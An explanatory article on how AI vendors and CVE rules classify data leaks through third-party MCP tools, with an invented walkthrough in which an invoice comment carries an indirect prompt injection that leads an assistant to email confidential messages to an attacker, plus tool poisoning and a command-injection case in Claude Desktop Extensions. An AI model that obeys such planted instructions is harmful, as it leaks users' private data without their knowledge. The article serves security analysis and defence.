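# How AI vendors classify data leaks through third-party MCP tools: model vulnerability or documented integration risk

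## How an MCP tool can leak data, and who controls each part

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. It lets an assistant look up a customer record, read a calendar or send an email. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business now build software for it too. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main developer kits.

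The same connections can carry private data out of an organisation. Security researchers reported a series of such leaks in 2025 and 2026. Some of the companies that received the reports treated the leak as a flaw in their own product and fixed it, while others said it was a known consequence of connecting third-party software. Judging between those answers requires knowing what the parts are and who runs each one.

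### The parts of an MCP system

The central component is a language model, a program that reads text and continues it. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, which other software carries out. The company that trained the model shapes how it responds to what it reads.

The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or Microsoft's Copilot. It assembles everything the model reads, passes on the model's tool requests and brings back the results, using a component called a client for each outside connection. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, user consent and the boundaries between servers. One company may make both the host and the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Desktop and Claude,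 but a host can also use another developer's model.

An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. Some servers run on the user's own computer and others run on the internet. Anyone can write one, and the protocol's designers made it a principle that servers should be "extremely easy to build". The server connects to a service, such as a billing database or a code-hosting site, which often belongs to another company and holds text from that company's own users. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more parties than a user and an application, and that the trust relationships can cross organisational boundaries.

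A server on the user's own machine is in practice a third-party software package that someone downloads and runs, commonly with the same privileges as the host. It depends on other packages, and pinning the server to one version does not necessarily pin those. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that in tests by the security company Corelight, pinned servers silently pulled in new dependencies. The user has even less control over a remote server, since its operator can change the program without anyone installing anything.

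### An invented example: the invoice tool

Larkfield, an imaginary furniture maker, buys timber from a supplier that offers customers an MCP server for looking up invoices. Larkfield's administrator connects this server to the staff's assistant, which already has access to company email.

1. The host asks the supplier's server for a list of its tools. The server returns their names with descriptions in plain language, and the host adds these to the text the model reads.
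2. A clerk asks the assistant whether March's invoices match the prices agreed by email.
3. The model requests the March invoices. The host passes the request to the server, which queries the supplier's billing system and returns the records.
4. The comment field on one invoice contains an instruction aimed at AI assistants: find confidential messages in the user's email and send them to a certain address. The model takes this for part of its task.
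5. The model searches the email. Nothing looks odd about that, because the clerk's own question called for an email search.
6. The model sends a message containing the confidential text to the address in the comment.
7. The clerk receives a correct comparison of the prices and notices nothing.

Security researchers call the instruction in the comment a prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. The injection is "indirect" when it arrives through a page, message, file or tool rather than from the user. Exfiltration is the transfer of the confidential text to someone not entitled to it.

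The data in this story leaked without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a computer. The email tool sent an email, and the invoice tool returned an invoice. Yet there were at least nine points where someone could have prevented the leak, and several parties control them.

| Point in the chain | What would have prevented the leak | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the server | Rejecting an unvetted server, or keeping it out of sessions that can read email | Larkfield's administrator; the host's vendor, if it vets servers |
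| Loading the tool descriptions | Showing them to a person, and asking again when they change | The host's vendor |
| Writing the invoice comment | Limiting who can write in that field | The supplier, as operator of the billing system |
| Returning the invoice | Removing or marking suspicious text | The server's author |
| Handing the invoice to the model | Screening it, and tightening approvals for the rest of the session | The host's vendor |
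| Reading the comment | Ignoring the instruction | The model's developer |
| Searching the email | Granting access to one folder instead of the whole mailbox | Larkfield's administrator, within the limits the email service and host offer |
| Requesting the outgoing message | Showing the clerk the recipient and full text before sending | The host's vendor builds the prompt; the clerk answers it |
| Delivering the message | Blocking unknown recipients | Larkfield's email administrator |

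The host's vendor controls more of these parts than anyone else, and the protocol's design makes that hard to avoid. Servers cannot read the whole conversation or access one another's data, so the supplier's server cannot read Larkfield's email. Only the host combines the invoice and the email, in the text it assembles for the model.

The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In a March post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) used the idea to argue that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". This particular leak required both the invoice tool and the email, which makes it harder to name one defective product.

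### Where the planted text comes from

The comment on the invoice could have three quite different origins, and the remedy depends on which it was.

If an attacker wrote the server or took it over, and gave it the supplier's name, they can plant instructions in any result it returns. They don't need the email tool to get data out, because they receive whatever the model writes into a request to the server. The obvious defence is to refuse the connection, but an attacker can wait until customers have approved the server before making it malicious.

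Tool poisoning puts the malicious instruction in the tool's own description. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems, treats it separately from injections in web pages, documents and emails, and explains that it appeals to attackers because models see these descriptions and users do not. The host loads the description at step 1, before anyone has looked up an invoice, so a poisoned tool can influence a session even if nobody calls it. Since the server supplies the description, poisoning normally means that the server is malicious or that someone has tampered with it. Microsoft has published its own account of the technique, which is covered with the Copilot cases.

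In the remaining case, neither the supplier nor its server is malicious, but a stranger has typed the instruction into a field that the server returns. This is common because many services exist to display what strangers write. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) gives examples from GitHub, where other users can edit the pull-request titles and profile biographies that a tool passes to the model. The paper tests a detection program on 95 tools with confirmed indirect-injection vulnerabilities, and the program missed one.

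It counts a tool as vulnerable if untrusted text can flow through the tool to a model, whether or not an attack succeeded against any particular model. It uses this definition because results would otherwise depend on which attack text and model the tester happened to choose. But the definition also places the flaw in the tool, and a tool's author could fairly object that a program for reading pull requests has to return their titles.

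### Why models still follow planted instructions

A language model receives instructions and data together, whereas a database can receive a command and its values through separate channels, so that nothing in a customer's name can become a command. The host joins the developer's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tool results into one sequence of text, and the model computes its continuation from all of it. Markers show where each piece begins and who supplied it. The model has learned in training to give some pieces more weight than others, but unusual wording can defeat this tendency. The developer can't simply train the model to ignore everything in tool results, because useful work often depends on them. For example, an assistant that is fixing a program has to act on the suggestions in error messages.

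Measurements from 2026 show that the tendency is still unreliable. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect injection in AI agents, found that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs across its models when another language model judged the results. A stricter automatic check put the average at 15.4%. The judged rate was 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since replaced by newer models. It was higher for the older GPT-5, at 26.3%, but lower than both for the small GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4%, so stronger models are not always more resistant.

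An attacker who can write one invoice comment can usually write ten. If each had an independent 12.6% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 74% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a vendor may notice them, but a defence that fails one time in eight is still a poor choice as the only protection for a company's mailbox.

The figures also vary widely by type of attack. *COPEX* (2026) tested nine models against 25 types of attack on MCP systems, running each pairing fifteen times. Instructions planted in files always worked on three of the models and never worked on three others. A different attack, which misled models about what a tool was for, worked on the latter three in at least 93% of runs. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injections in industrial documents succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 62.8% of the trials on procurement tasks, the closest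 match to Larkfield's invoices.

Ranking models by injection success rates is risky. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with injections from an automated attacker. The report advises caution when comparing models because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. It is also hard for a vendor to treat injection as a flaw in the model, because a new version may lower the success rate, but none so far has lowered it enough to count as a fix.

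The MCP maintainers accepted this in their March post, where they wrote that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded. For anything that needs a guarantee, they pointed to controls outside the model, such as network restrictions and sandboxing (running a program with little access to anything else).

### What the specification and the vendors ask of each party

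Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview page of the November 2025 revision, anticipates most of these dangers in its security principles. Users must understand and consent to all access to their data. Hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The *Specification* acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves that to those who build with it.

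The page gives words such as MUST and SHOULD their formal meaning only when they are in capitals, and the rule on consent uses a lowercase "must". On a literal reading, a host that runs a tool without asking therefore ignores a principle but doesn't break a formal requirement.

The latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, uses firmer language in places. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires that servers "sanitize tool outputs", using the word MUST. It uses SHOULD, which marks a recommendation, for clients asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and checking results before passing them to the model. Clients SHOULD also show the user what a tool is about to receive, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The revision also recommends that a person who can deny tool calls always be present.

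So the server, whose author may be the attacker, has the stronger duty, and the host's side, where the invoice and the email come together, has the weaker one. Even an honest server author has trouble sanitising text that may contain instructions in ordinary English, because there is no known set of characters to neutralise, as there is for a web page.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) called the July release candidate the largest revision since launch. The protocol no longer keeps a session between client and server, so each request now carries everything needed to process it. Servers may question a user only while handling a request from the client. Several changes tighten authorisation, which determines what a caller may do on a server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences from the November text, includes no new rule on planted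 instructions and no change to the consent principles. Larkfield's leak would have run the same way before and after the July revision.

SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarised an analysis by the internet company Akamai, which credited the revision with removing some older weaknesses but warned that it put a greater burden on developers and operators. Kale made the same argument, using the example of servers that need to remember something between requests. These servers now issue a "handle", a string that the model passes back later. A planted instruction could give the model an attacker's handle or expose a genuine one. Responsibility is clear in this case at least. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, so a server that does has a bug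 that its author can fix.

In their documentation, vendors rely heavily on users to choose trustworthy servers. In *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, which covers remote servers that customers add themselves, Anthropic says it has not verified these services. It tells customers to connect only to servers from organisations they trust, watch for changes in how a tool behaves, and choose "Allow always" only for tools they would let run unsupervised. It also warns that malicious servers may include hidden instructions, which Claude's protections "attempt to block".

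That advice helps against a malicious server or a poisoned description. It does little for Larkfield if the supplier is trustworthy but a stranger wrote the comment. Consent is also limited in Claude's Research feature, where the model can call connector tools without further approval and Anthropic advises customers to disable any tools that can write to outside applications. Even a read-only tool can leak data, because whoever runs the server receives the text of each query.

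Anthropic reviews some of the servers in its public directory. It tests those labeled "Verified" for quality and compatibility, and screens "Community" ones without examining them in depth. Anthropic says that verification is not a security audit and that a developer can change a tool afterwards. Whether such a change should count as a security event is still undecided. The Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group lists the question for discussion, with a new version number and a new request for approval as the alternatives.

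### CVEs, advisories and bounties

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability in one or more products. For example, CVE-2025-32711 refers to a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, also known as EchoLeak. Researchers, vendors and customers' security teams use the identifier to confirm they mean the same flaw, and scanning software uses it to find affected systems. Authorised organisations, often the product's own supplier, assign CVEs using a formal test of what counts as a vulnerability. GitHub assigns them for the MCP specification and official developer kits, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which also excludes a list of behaviours that the project considers intentional.

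An advisory is a vendor's public notice of a flaw, listing the affected versions and the fix. It usually cites a CVE if one exists, but a vendor can publish an advisory without one. Advisories matter most for software that customers install themselves, because those customers need to know when an update is urgent. When a vendor fixes a service on its own servers, customers may not need to do anything and may never learn that their data was at risk.

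A bug bounty is a payment to someone who reports a flaw privately. The vendor decides which products and kinds of flaw qualify, so it can refuse to pay for a real flaw. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reference servers, which are sample programs for developers to learn from, accept reports of flaws but pay no bounties for them. A vendor that pays a bounty does not have to tell the public anything about the flaw.

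If a researcher reported the Larkfield leak to the assistant's vendor, the vendor could call it a model vulnerability, meaning a flaw in how the model follows instructions found in tool output. It could look for the fault in the host, which let confidential text leave without showing it to the clerk, or send the researcher to the supplier. Or it could call the leak a documented integration risk, meaning a danger that it had described in advance and that is the responsibility of whoever connected the tool. That last term is a descriptive label with no official standing. Classifying the leak means deciding which product, if any, contained a flaw that its maker ought to have fixed, and whether a warning in the documentation changes the answer.

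## What counts as a vulnerability under the CVE rules

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are the organisations that assign CVEs, each within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern all of them, and version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. A vendor can fix a leak, or pay the person who reported it, without consulting these rules. But the rules publicly define a vulnerability, so anyone can use them to check a vendor's claim that a leak does not qualify.

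### The definition

The CVE rules define a vulnerability in two parts, joined by a semicolon. The first is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The rules do not specify whether a case must satisfy both parts.

The invented Larkfield leak, which began with a stranger's comment on an invoice, clearly caused a loss of confidentiality. A vendor can still deny that any one product had a weakness, since each component worked as designed. The part of the definition about security policy does not mention a product, so on that reading the leak could qualify anyway. However, every CVE record must name at least one affected product, so someone would still have to choose one.

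The rules do not define "explicit or implicit security policy" and leave its meaning to each CNA's judgment. In ordinary usage, an explicit policy is a written one, such as a statement that the assistant always asks before sending email. An implicit policy is what users can reasonably count on without being told, such as that strangers can't read their inbox. The rule on physical attacks shows that a product's promises can affect whether something counts as a vulnerability. Being able to take a device apart is not normally a vulnerability, but if the device is supposed to erase its data after several failed logins, a way around that protection is one.

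Larkfield could argue that every email system has an implicit policy against letting strangers direct it. The vendor could answer that its documentation warned about malicious instructions in connected tools, so no customer could have relied on such a policy. The definition does not specify whether a warning can cancel an implicit policy, and the rules address documentation only in relation to configuration settings.

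### The rules that decide MCP cases

The rules use MUST for obligations, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for discretion. Most rules relevant to MCP leaks use SHOULD, so a CNA has some room to depart from them.

If a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs SHOULD agree (rule 4.1.1), so a vendor that announces a security fix has largely settled the question. No matching rule applies when a supplier determines that there is no vulnerability, so other CNAs can treat a vendor's rejection of a report as an opinion.

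A condition with no security impact SHOULD NOT count as a vulnerability (4.1.2). The listed impacts include an increase in an attacker's access, and the Larkfield leak easily qualifies. The rule does exclude some reports of prompt injection, such as one where a planted comment makes an assistant answer in rhyme, because the attacker gains nothing even though the model followed the comment.

Rule 4.1.3 separates the settings a product ships with from those its users choose.

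| Setting | Is it a vulnerability? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A default with surprising or poorly documented security behaviour | SHOULD count | 4.1.3.2 |
| A default that enables direct exploitation | SHOULD count | 4.1.3.3 |
| A default that is consistently well documented and widely known | CNA MAY decide it does not count | 4.1.3.4 |
| A change from the default by an authorised user, if well documented or commonly understood | SHOULD NOT count | 4.1.3.5 |

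Documentation helps a vendor much more when the user changed the setting than when the setting is the default. If a default is both documented and widely known, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may decide that it is not a vulnerability, but does not have to. An assistant that sends email without asking might be both well documented and directly exploitable, and the rules do not specify whether the provision on documented defaults or the one on exploitable defaults takes precedence. If a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs SHOULD accept that there was one (4.1.3.6).

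Under Rule 4.1.6, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique, such as a malware scanner, SHOULD NOT count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The phrase "inherently imperfect" fits a filter that looks for planted instructions, and arguably also a model's trained tendency to ignore them.

A CNA could defend counting this leak as either one vulnerability or two. Under rule 4.1.9, CNAs SHOULD consider whether problems can be fixed independently and give separate vulnerabilities separate CVEs. The supplier's server could stop returning suspicious comments, and the host could start asking for confirmation before it sends email, which suggests two vulnerabilities in two products. But under rule 4.1.10, interdependent conditions count as a single vulnerability, and this leak required both the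 comment and the email sent without confirmation.

The August 2026 revision expanded the guidance on defaults and clarified rule 4.1.6. The CVE Program does not apply such changes to existing assignments. A vendor that answered a report in 2025 was using an earlier version of the rules.

### Who makes the decision

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE or decline. If it declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public.

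If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines, or fails to respond within 72 hours, a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, MUST make its own determination. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it MUST direct another CNA, often a "CNA of last resort", to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the supplier finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute process. A supplier that accepts the flaw but declines to assign a CVE can't block one, because another CNA with suitable scope may assign it. Publishing therefore gets a researcher a second opinion sooner, but it exposes users if the leak still works.

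CNAs MUST NOT base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the rule names both cloud services and artificial intelligence. The CVE Program introduced this principle in 2024, announcing that nothing was "automatically out of bounds". In the same announcement, it left suppliers considerable discretion. CNAs SHOULD disclose and assign when a vulnerability could cause significant harm or requires others to act, but the CNA decides what "significant harm" means.

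The main AI vendors are all CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for their own products. OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers its products and services but excludes "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), hallucinations and similar model behaviour. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVEs for server-side issues and does not assign them for misconfigurations. The policy does not mention indirect prompt injection, so a leak through a connected tool could count either as excluded model behaviour or as an in-scope technical flaw that compromises the confidentiality of data.

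OpenAI's exclusion of server-side issues comes close to deciding by technology type, which the rules prohibit. OpenAI could reply that the word "generally" in its policy leaves room for exceptions, and that customers have nothing to install when it fixes its own servers. The policy may not be final, because when a supplier documents in advance that it will not assign CVE IDs, a Root must consider a publicly disclosed flaw just as it would after an individual refusal.

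Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026 (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). Its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counted 27 CVEs for Anthropic products by 12 May, so other CNAs must have assigned those. When Anthropic declined a report before July, it was deciding whether to fix the issue and had no right of first refusal over assigning a CVE.

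Microsoft and Google have been CNAs for much longer. Microsoft covers its own products, and Google has several CNAs for units such as Chrome, Android and Google Cloud.

The CVE Program's newer *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets selected AI companies assign CVEs for flaws that their models find in other people's software. It runs for six months, followed by a review. Participants may not assign a CVE for a product whose supplier is itself a CNA, so Anthropic could not use the pilot to issue one for ChatGPT. If the supplier is not a CNA, which could easily be the case for an independently written MCP server, a participant can assign a CVE after 72 hours if nobody else has.

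Under the pilot's instructions, participants also should not assign a CVE ID when untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. A vendor could apply the same reasoning to an unusual combination of MCP servers, though the instruction binds only pilot participants.

Disputes over CVE records do not always end in agreement. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a command-injection flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code and is marked "Disputed". At its October 2025 meeting, the CVE Board (2025), which manages the rules, discussed records that stay disputed permanently. Some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to show both positions and let the record's users decide.

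### The argument for "integration risk"

The best argument for treating the Larkfield leak as a documented integration risk has five premises.

1. No product had a weakness. The definition requires one, and both the invoice tool and the email tool did exactly what their makers intended. The reply is that a design can be weak without malfunctioning. The rules recognise this when they count insecure defaults, which are settings that someone chose on purpose.

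2. An authorised user created the exposure. Larkfield's administrator connected the server, and rule 4.1.3.5 recommends against a CVE for well-documented changes of that kind. This is the vendor's strongest point. The reply is that the administrator authorised a connection for looking up invoices. Whether the assistant may then email a stranger without asking is a separate setting, and it may well be a default.

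3. The vendor gave a warning. Rule 4.1.3.4 lets a CNA exclude well-documented defaults. But it says MAY, and it requires that the default also be widely known. A general warning about malicious servers may not even describe this case, because the supplier's server was honest and the instruction came from a stranger.

4. Resistance to injection is an imperfect defence, and rule 4.1.6 excludes ways around such defences. That works well against a report whose only complaint is that a model obeyed a planted sentence. It works less well when the report also identifies a missing approval step, since showing the recipient's address to the clerk does not depend on detecting anything.

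5. Nobody can issue a complete fix. No model reliably ignores planted instructions, so a CVE would stay open forever. This is the weakest premise. Rule 4.2.7 states that CNAs SHOULD assign CVEs whether or not a fix exists. The host's vendor could also prevent this particular leak without changing the model.

### The argument for "vulnerability"

The opposing argument needs only four premises, and vendors have a serious reply to each.

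1. The attacker gained access to confidential data, so there was a security impact under rule 4.1.2. A vendor may answer that researchers often demonstrate leaks in a setup they built themselves, with every permission granted and every prompt switched off. The rules allow for this. An impact that depends on an authorised user's well-documented changes may not justify a CVE.

2. The leak violated at least an implicit policy, because no company intends to let a stranger's invoice comment control its email. The vendor's reply is that an implicit policy can mean whatever the reporter wants it to mean. That is a fair worry about the wording, though in this example it is hard to find a customer who would accept the opposite policy.

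3. The host had a weakness that its vendor could fix independently, as rule 4.1.9 contemplates. It combined untrusted text with private email and then sent a message without showing it to anyone. The vendor can answer that confirmation prompts involve a trade-off. People who see forty a day stop reading them, and a product that asks less often is not necessarily defective.

4. A doubtful case should receive a CVE. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort SHOULD err on the side of assignment, so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue. The vendor can reply that it has no doubt, and the rule has no effect on a CNA that is sincerely certain. A Root that reviews the refusal may be less certain.

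The main disagreement is over what a user authorises by connecting a tool. The narrower reading, that the user authorises only the connection itself, fits rule 4.1.3.5 better, because the rule refers to a change the user made and doesn't mention what others may later do as a result. On that reading, how a leak is classified depends on details such as which settings were defaults and whether a control failed.

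### Injections that did receive a CVE

CVE-2026-13341 shows that a supplier can treat indirect injection as an ordinary flaw. It affects Kong's Konnect MCP server, which connects AI agents to Kong's platform for managing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Eli Ainhorn of Noma Security found that someone could plant instructions in analytics data that the server returned. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55525* (2026) attributes the flaw to the server not properly validating this data before passing it to the model. An agent that followed the instructions could use its own permissions to send unintended requests to Konnect and expose sensitive data.

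Kong assigned the CVE itself and published it on 3 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13341* (2026) gives a severity of 7.4 out of 10 and lists all versions before 1.0.0 as affected. Kong could have argued that its server returned the data accurately and the agent was at fault. It instead found a vulnerability in its own product, so other CNAs SHOULD agree under rule 4.1.1. The case is therefore a useful precedent for server authors, but less useful for someone with a complaint about a host. It's also easier than Larkfield's case in one respect, because one company owned the server, the platform and the data path.

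Kong classified the flaw as CWE-20, improper input validation, under the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. The catalogue has a more specific entry for language models, CWE-1427, which describes a product that builds prompts in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces this entry and lists the CVEs that cite it.

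According to the entry's usage note, indirect injection may need a different category if the root cause is the product building prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted. This makes Kong's choice understandable. The entry places the weakness mainly in the application's design, but it also lists training that does not account for malicious input as a possible origin, so the catalogue does not rule out a flaw in a model.

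CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, lists 32 CVEs under CWE-1427. That count is a poor measure of how often prompt injection receives a CVE, because it omits Kong's record and includes an IBM operating-system flaw whose description involves a library call and no language model. The relevant entries include CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to extract the contents of private issues from GitLab, a code-hosting service. Another, CVE-2026-126767, concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions to a logged-in user. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned that CVE even though the attacker gained much less than in the Larkfield example.

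### Three versions of the invoice leak

Suppose first that the host's vendor supplies the invoice connector, turns it on for everyone and lets the assistant send email without asking the user. Anyone who can write an invoice comment can then exploit these defaults directly, so rule 4.1.3.3 recommends treating them as a vulnerability in the host. The vendor's remaining defence is that the defaults are consistently well documented and widely known, but a paragraph in a help article would probably not meet both conditions. If the vendor responded to the report by making the assistant ask before sending each message, other CNAs SHOULD agree that a vulnerability had existed.

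The answer is different if Larkfield's administrator added the supplier's server by hand and set the assistant to send email without asking for approval. The administrator made both changes, and rule 4.1.3.5 would cover them if the documentation was clear. "Integration risk" would then be the better description of the host's part. The case for that description would be much weaker if the administrator had only added the server and the vendor had shipped the assistant with email approvals off.

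A host can still have a vulnerability of its own when the user added the server by hand. Vulners' *CVE-2026-30856* describes an AI application, WeKnora, that built tool names in a way that allowed two tools to collide. A malicious remote server could exploit this to hijack calls meant for another tool and potentially extract the conversation. Although the user had connected the server, WeKnora's naming scheme was a separate error that the project could correct. The supplier's server in the Larkfield example might also deserve a CVE, by the reasoning Kong applied to its own server.

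In the last version, the malicious instruction is in the invoice tool's description. If an attacker wrote the whole server for this purpose, the server is malware, and general-purpose malicious code MUST NOT count as a vulnerability (4.1.7). If the attacker tampered with the supplier's genuine server, a CNA MAY treat the altered product as a vulnerability (4.1.8). Either way, customers need to know whether the host handled the description safely. If the host's vendor promised that it would ask for approval again when a description changes, and it does not, the host has violated an explicit policy. Without that promise, the vendor has a better defence, particularly if the administrator approved the server after reading a clear warning.

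The protocol also provides for passing the tool description to the model, and rule 4.2.14 covers flaws that arise from a shared specification. If the specification can be used securely, each vulnerable implementation MUST get its own CVE; otherwise, a single CVE MUST cover the problem. A CNA that is unsure SHOULD also assign separate CVEs. MCP's recommendations on showing tool inputs and confirming sensitive operations suggest that a reasonably secure way exists, so hosts that don't follow them would probably get separate CVEs.

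### Why a CVE rarely names a model

A model CVE would list a model, such as a version of Claude or GPT, as the affected product. Such records are hard to find, and several that look like examples concern other software:

- GCVE has a product entry called "claude" under Anthropic, but the CVE linked to it concerns the Windows installer.
- CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* includes a flaw in "the ChatGPT system", which is about how the service displays a type of image file.
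- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) covers a CVE that OpenAI assigned for its Atlas browser.

A CVE record may identify an affected product by date, so it can cover a hosted model even if the company changes the model without giving customers a version number. The ChatGPT record, for example, covers the system "through 2025-03-30". There is also a special tag for products available only as hosted services. Models that people download usually have version numbers, so the common explanation that version numbers are missing does not apply to them.

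It is also hard to say when a model is "affected" by an attack that works only some of the time. If an injection succeeds in one run out of eight, a CNA has no obvious threshold to apply, and a small change in wording can alter the rate. But the rules set no minimum success rate, and vendors routinely accept as vulnerabilities flaws in conventional software that attackers can trigger only occasionally, such as when two operations happen in a particular order.

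Without a discrete patch, a CVE record might never list a fixed version. Rule 4.2.7 allows this, but if susceptibility to injection were a vulnerability, nearly every model would have one, and the identifiers would not help a customer choose between models. Rule 4.1.6 gives CNAs a reason to avoid that result by treating a model's resistance to injection as an imperfect defence.

In practice, CNAs look for a conventional error in the software around the model. In Amazon's CVE-2026-136267, for example, published in November 2026, planted content could cause commands to run in Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted programming environment, when the agent used certain models. The record names five models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, but it lists Kiro Web as the affected product, identifies the affected period by date and attributes the flaw to poor sanitisation of the content. The attack depends on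 the models' behaviour, but Amazon fixed its own application.

CVE-2026-34451 is a similar example from Anthropic's TypeScript developer kit. The flaw was a faulty check that was supposed to keep file operations inside one directory. CVELogic describes how a model influenced by prompt injection could supply a specially written file path, so the injection was only the attacker's means of exploiting the flaw.

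### Guidance specific to AI

The CVE Program formed a working group on AI in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook to help organisations that release AI products decide when a flaw should receive a CVE. The draft covered prompt injection and errors in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The Kong, GitLab and Kiro Web cases all fit that view, although CNAs that expect flaws in applications may also be less inclined to attribute a flaw to a model.

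The board was still discussing the draft at that meeting, including whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. Members also broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI in July, but its notes do not mention the playbook. They focus on the large number of flaws that AI tools discover in other software, and they record no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme. The August rules mention AI only in forbidding decisions based on technology type, and they contain nothing specific to prompt injection.

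*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed records from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the existing system could capture AI flaws adequately. GovExec (2026) reported in August that Cerkovnik, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had warned that the CVE programme may need AI expertise in its leadership and that narrow rules on board membership could make this difficult. Under rule 4.4.4, the programme MUST consider new guidance if a consensus develops around a "Vulnerability-like" issue. Vendors' replies to MCP reports so far show little sign of such a consensus.

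## Claude Desktop Extensions: one report fixed, one declined

Two security companies reported that planted text could make Claude Desktop, the app people install to use Claude on their computers, run an attacker's programs. Anthropic fixed the flaws that Koi Security reported in 2025, but declined to act on a similar attack that LayerX published in February 2026.

Both reports concern Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. *Desktop Extensions*, Anthropic's 2025 launch post, describes each extension as a zip archive containing the server and a metadata file. An extension runs on the user's computer with the user's privileges and without a sandbox, so it can open the user's files and start other programs. Both companies contrasted this with Chrome extensions, which are just as easy to install but run inside a sandbox.

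Both companies demonstrated code execution, meaning that a program of the attacker's choice ran on the victim's machine. An attacker who can run programs can steal data, such as documents and saved passwords, but can also change settings or install software that stays after the session ends.

### Koi Security's report

Koi Security's *PromptJacking* describes the same coding error, known as command injection, in three extensions that Anthropic wrote and published for controlling Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Together, the extensions had more than 350,000 downloads.

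To open a web page, the Chrome extension wrote a short script for the Mac and pasted in the address Claude supplied. It did not "escape" the address, which means marking special characters so that the computer treats them as ordinary text. This kind of mistake, which programmers have known about for decades, meant that certain punctuation could end the address early and the Mac would run the rest as commands.

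An attacker could exploit the error remotely. Koi gave the example of a user who asks Claude where to play paddle in Brooklyn. Claude searches the web and reads a malicious page containing instructions to open a specially written address in Chrome. Claude passes the address to the extension, and the attacker's commands run.

This attack also began with a prompt injection, but Anthropic could fix the flaw without making Claude better at recognising injections. The corrected extensions escape the text before putting it into a script. A malicious page might still cause Claude to open an address, but the address can no longer run as a command.

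Koi reported the flaws on 3 July 2025 through HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports. Anthropic assessed them and began partial fixes between 14 July and 14 August. It released complete fixes in version 0.1.9 on 28 August, and Koi verified them on 19 September. Anthropic confirmed the flaws as high severity, with a score of 8.9 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. Koi published its findings on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

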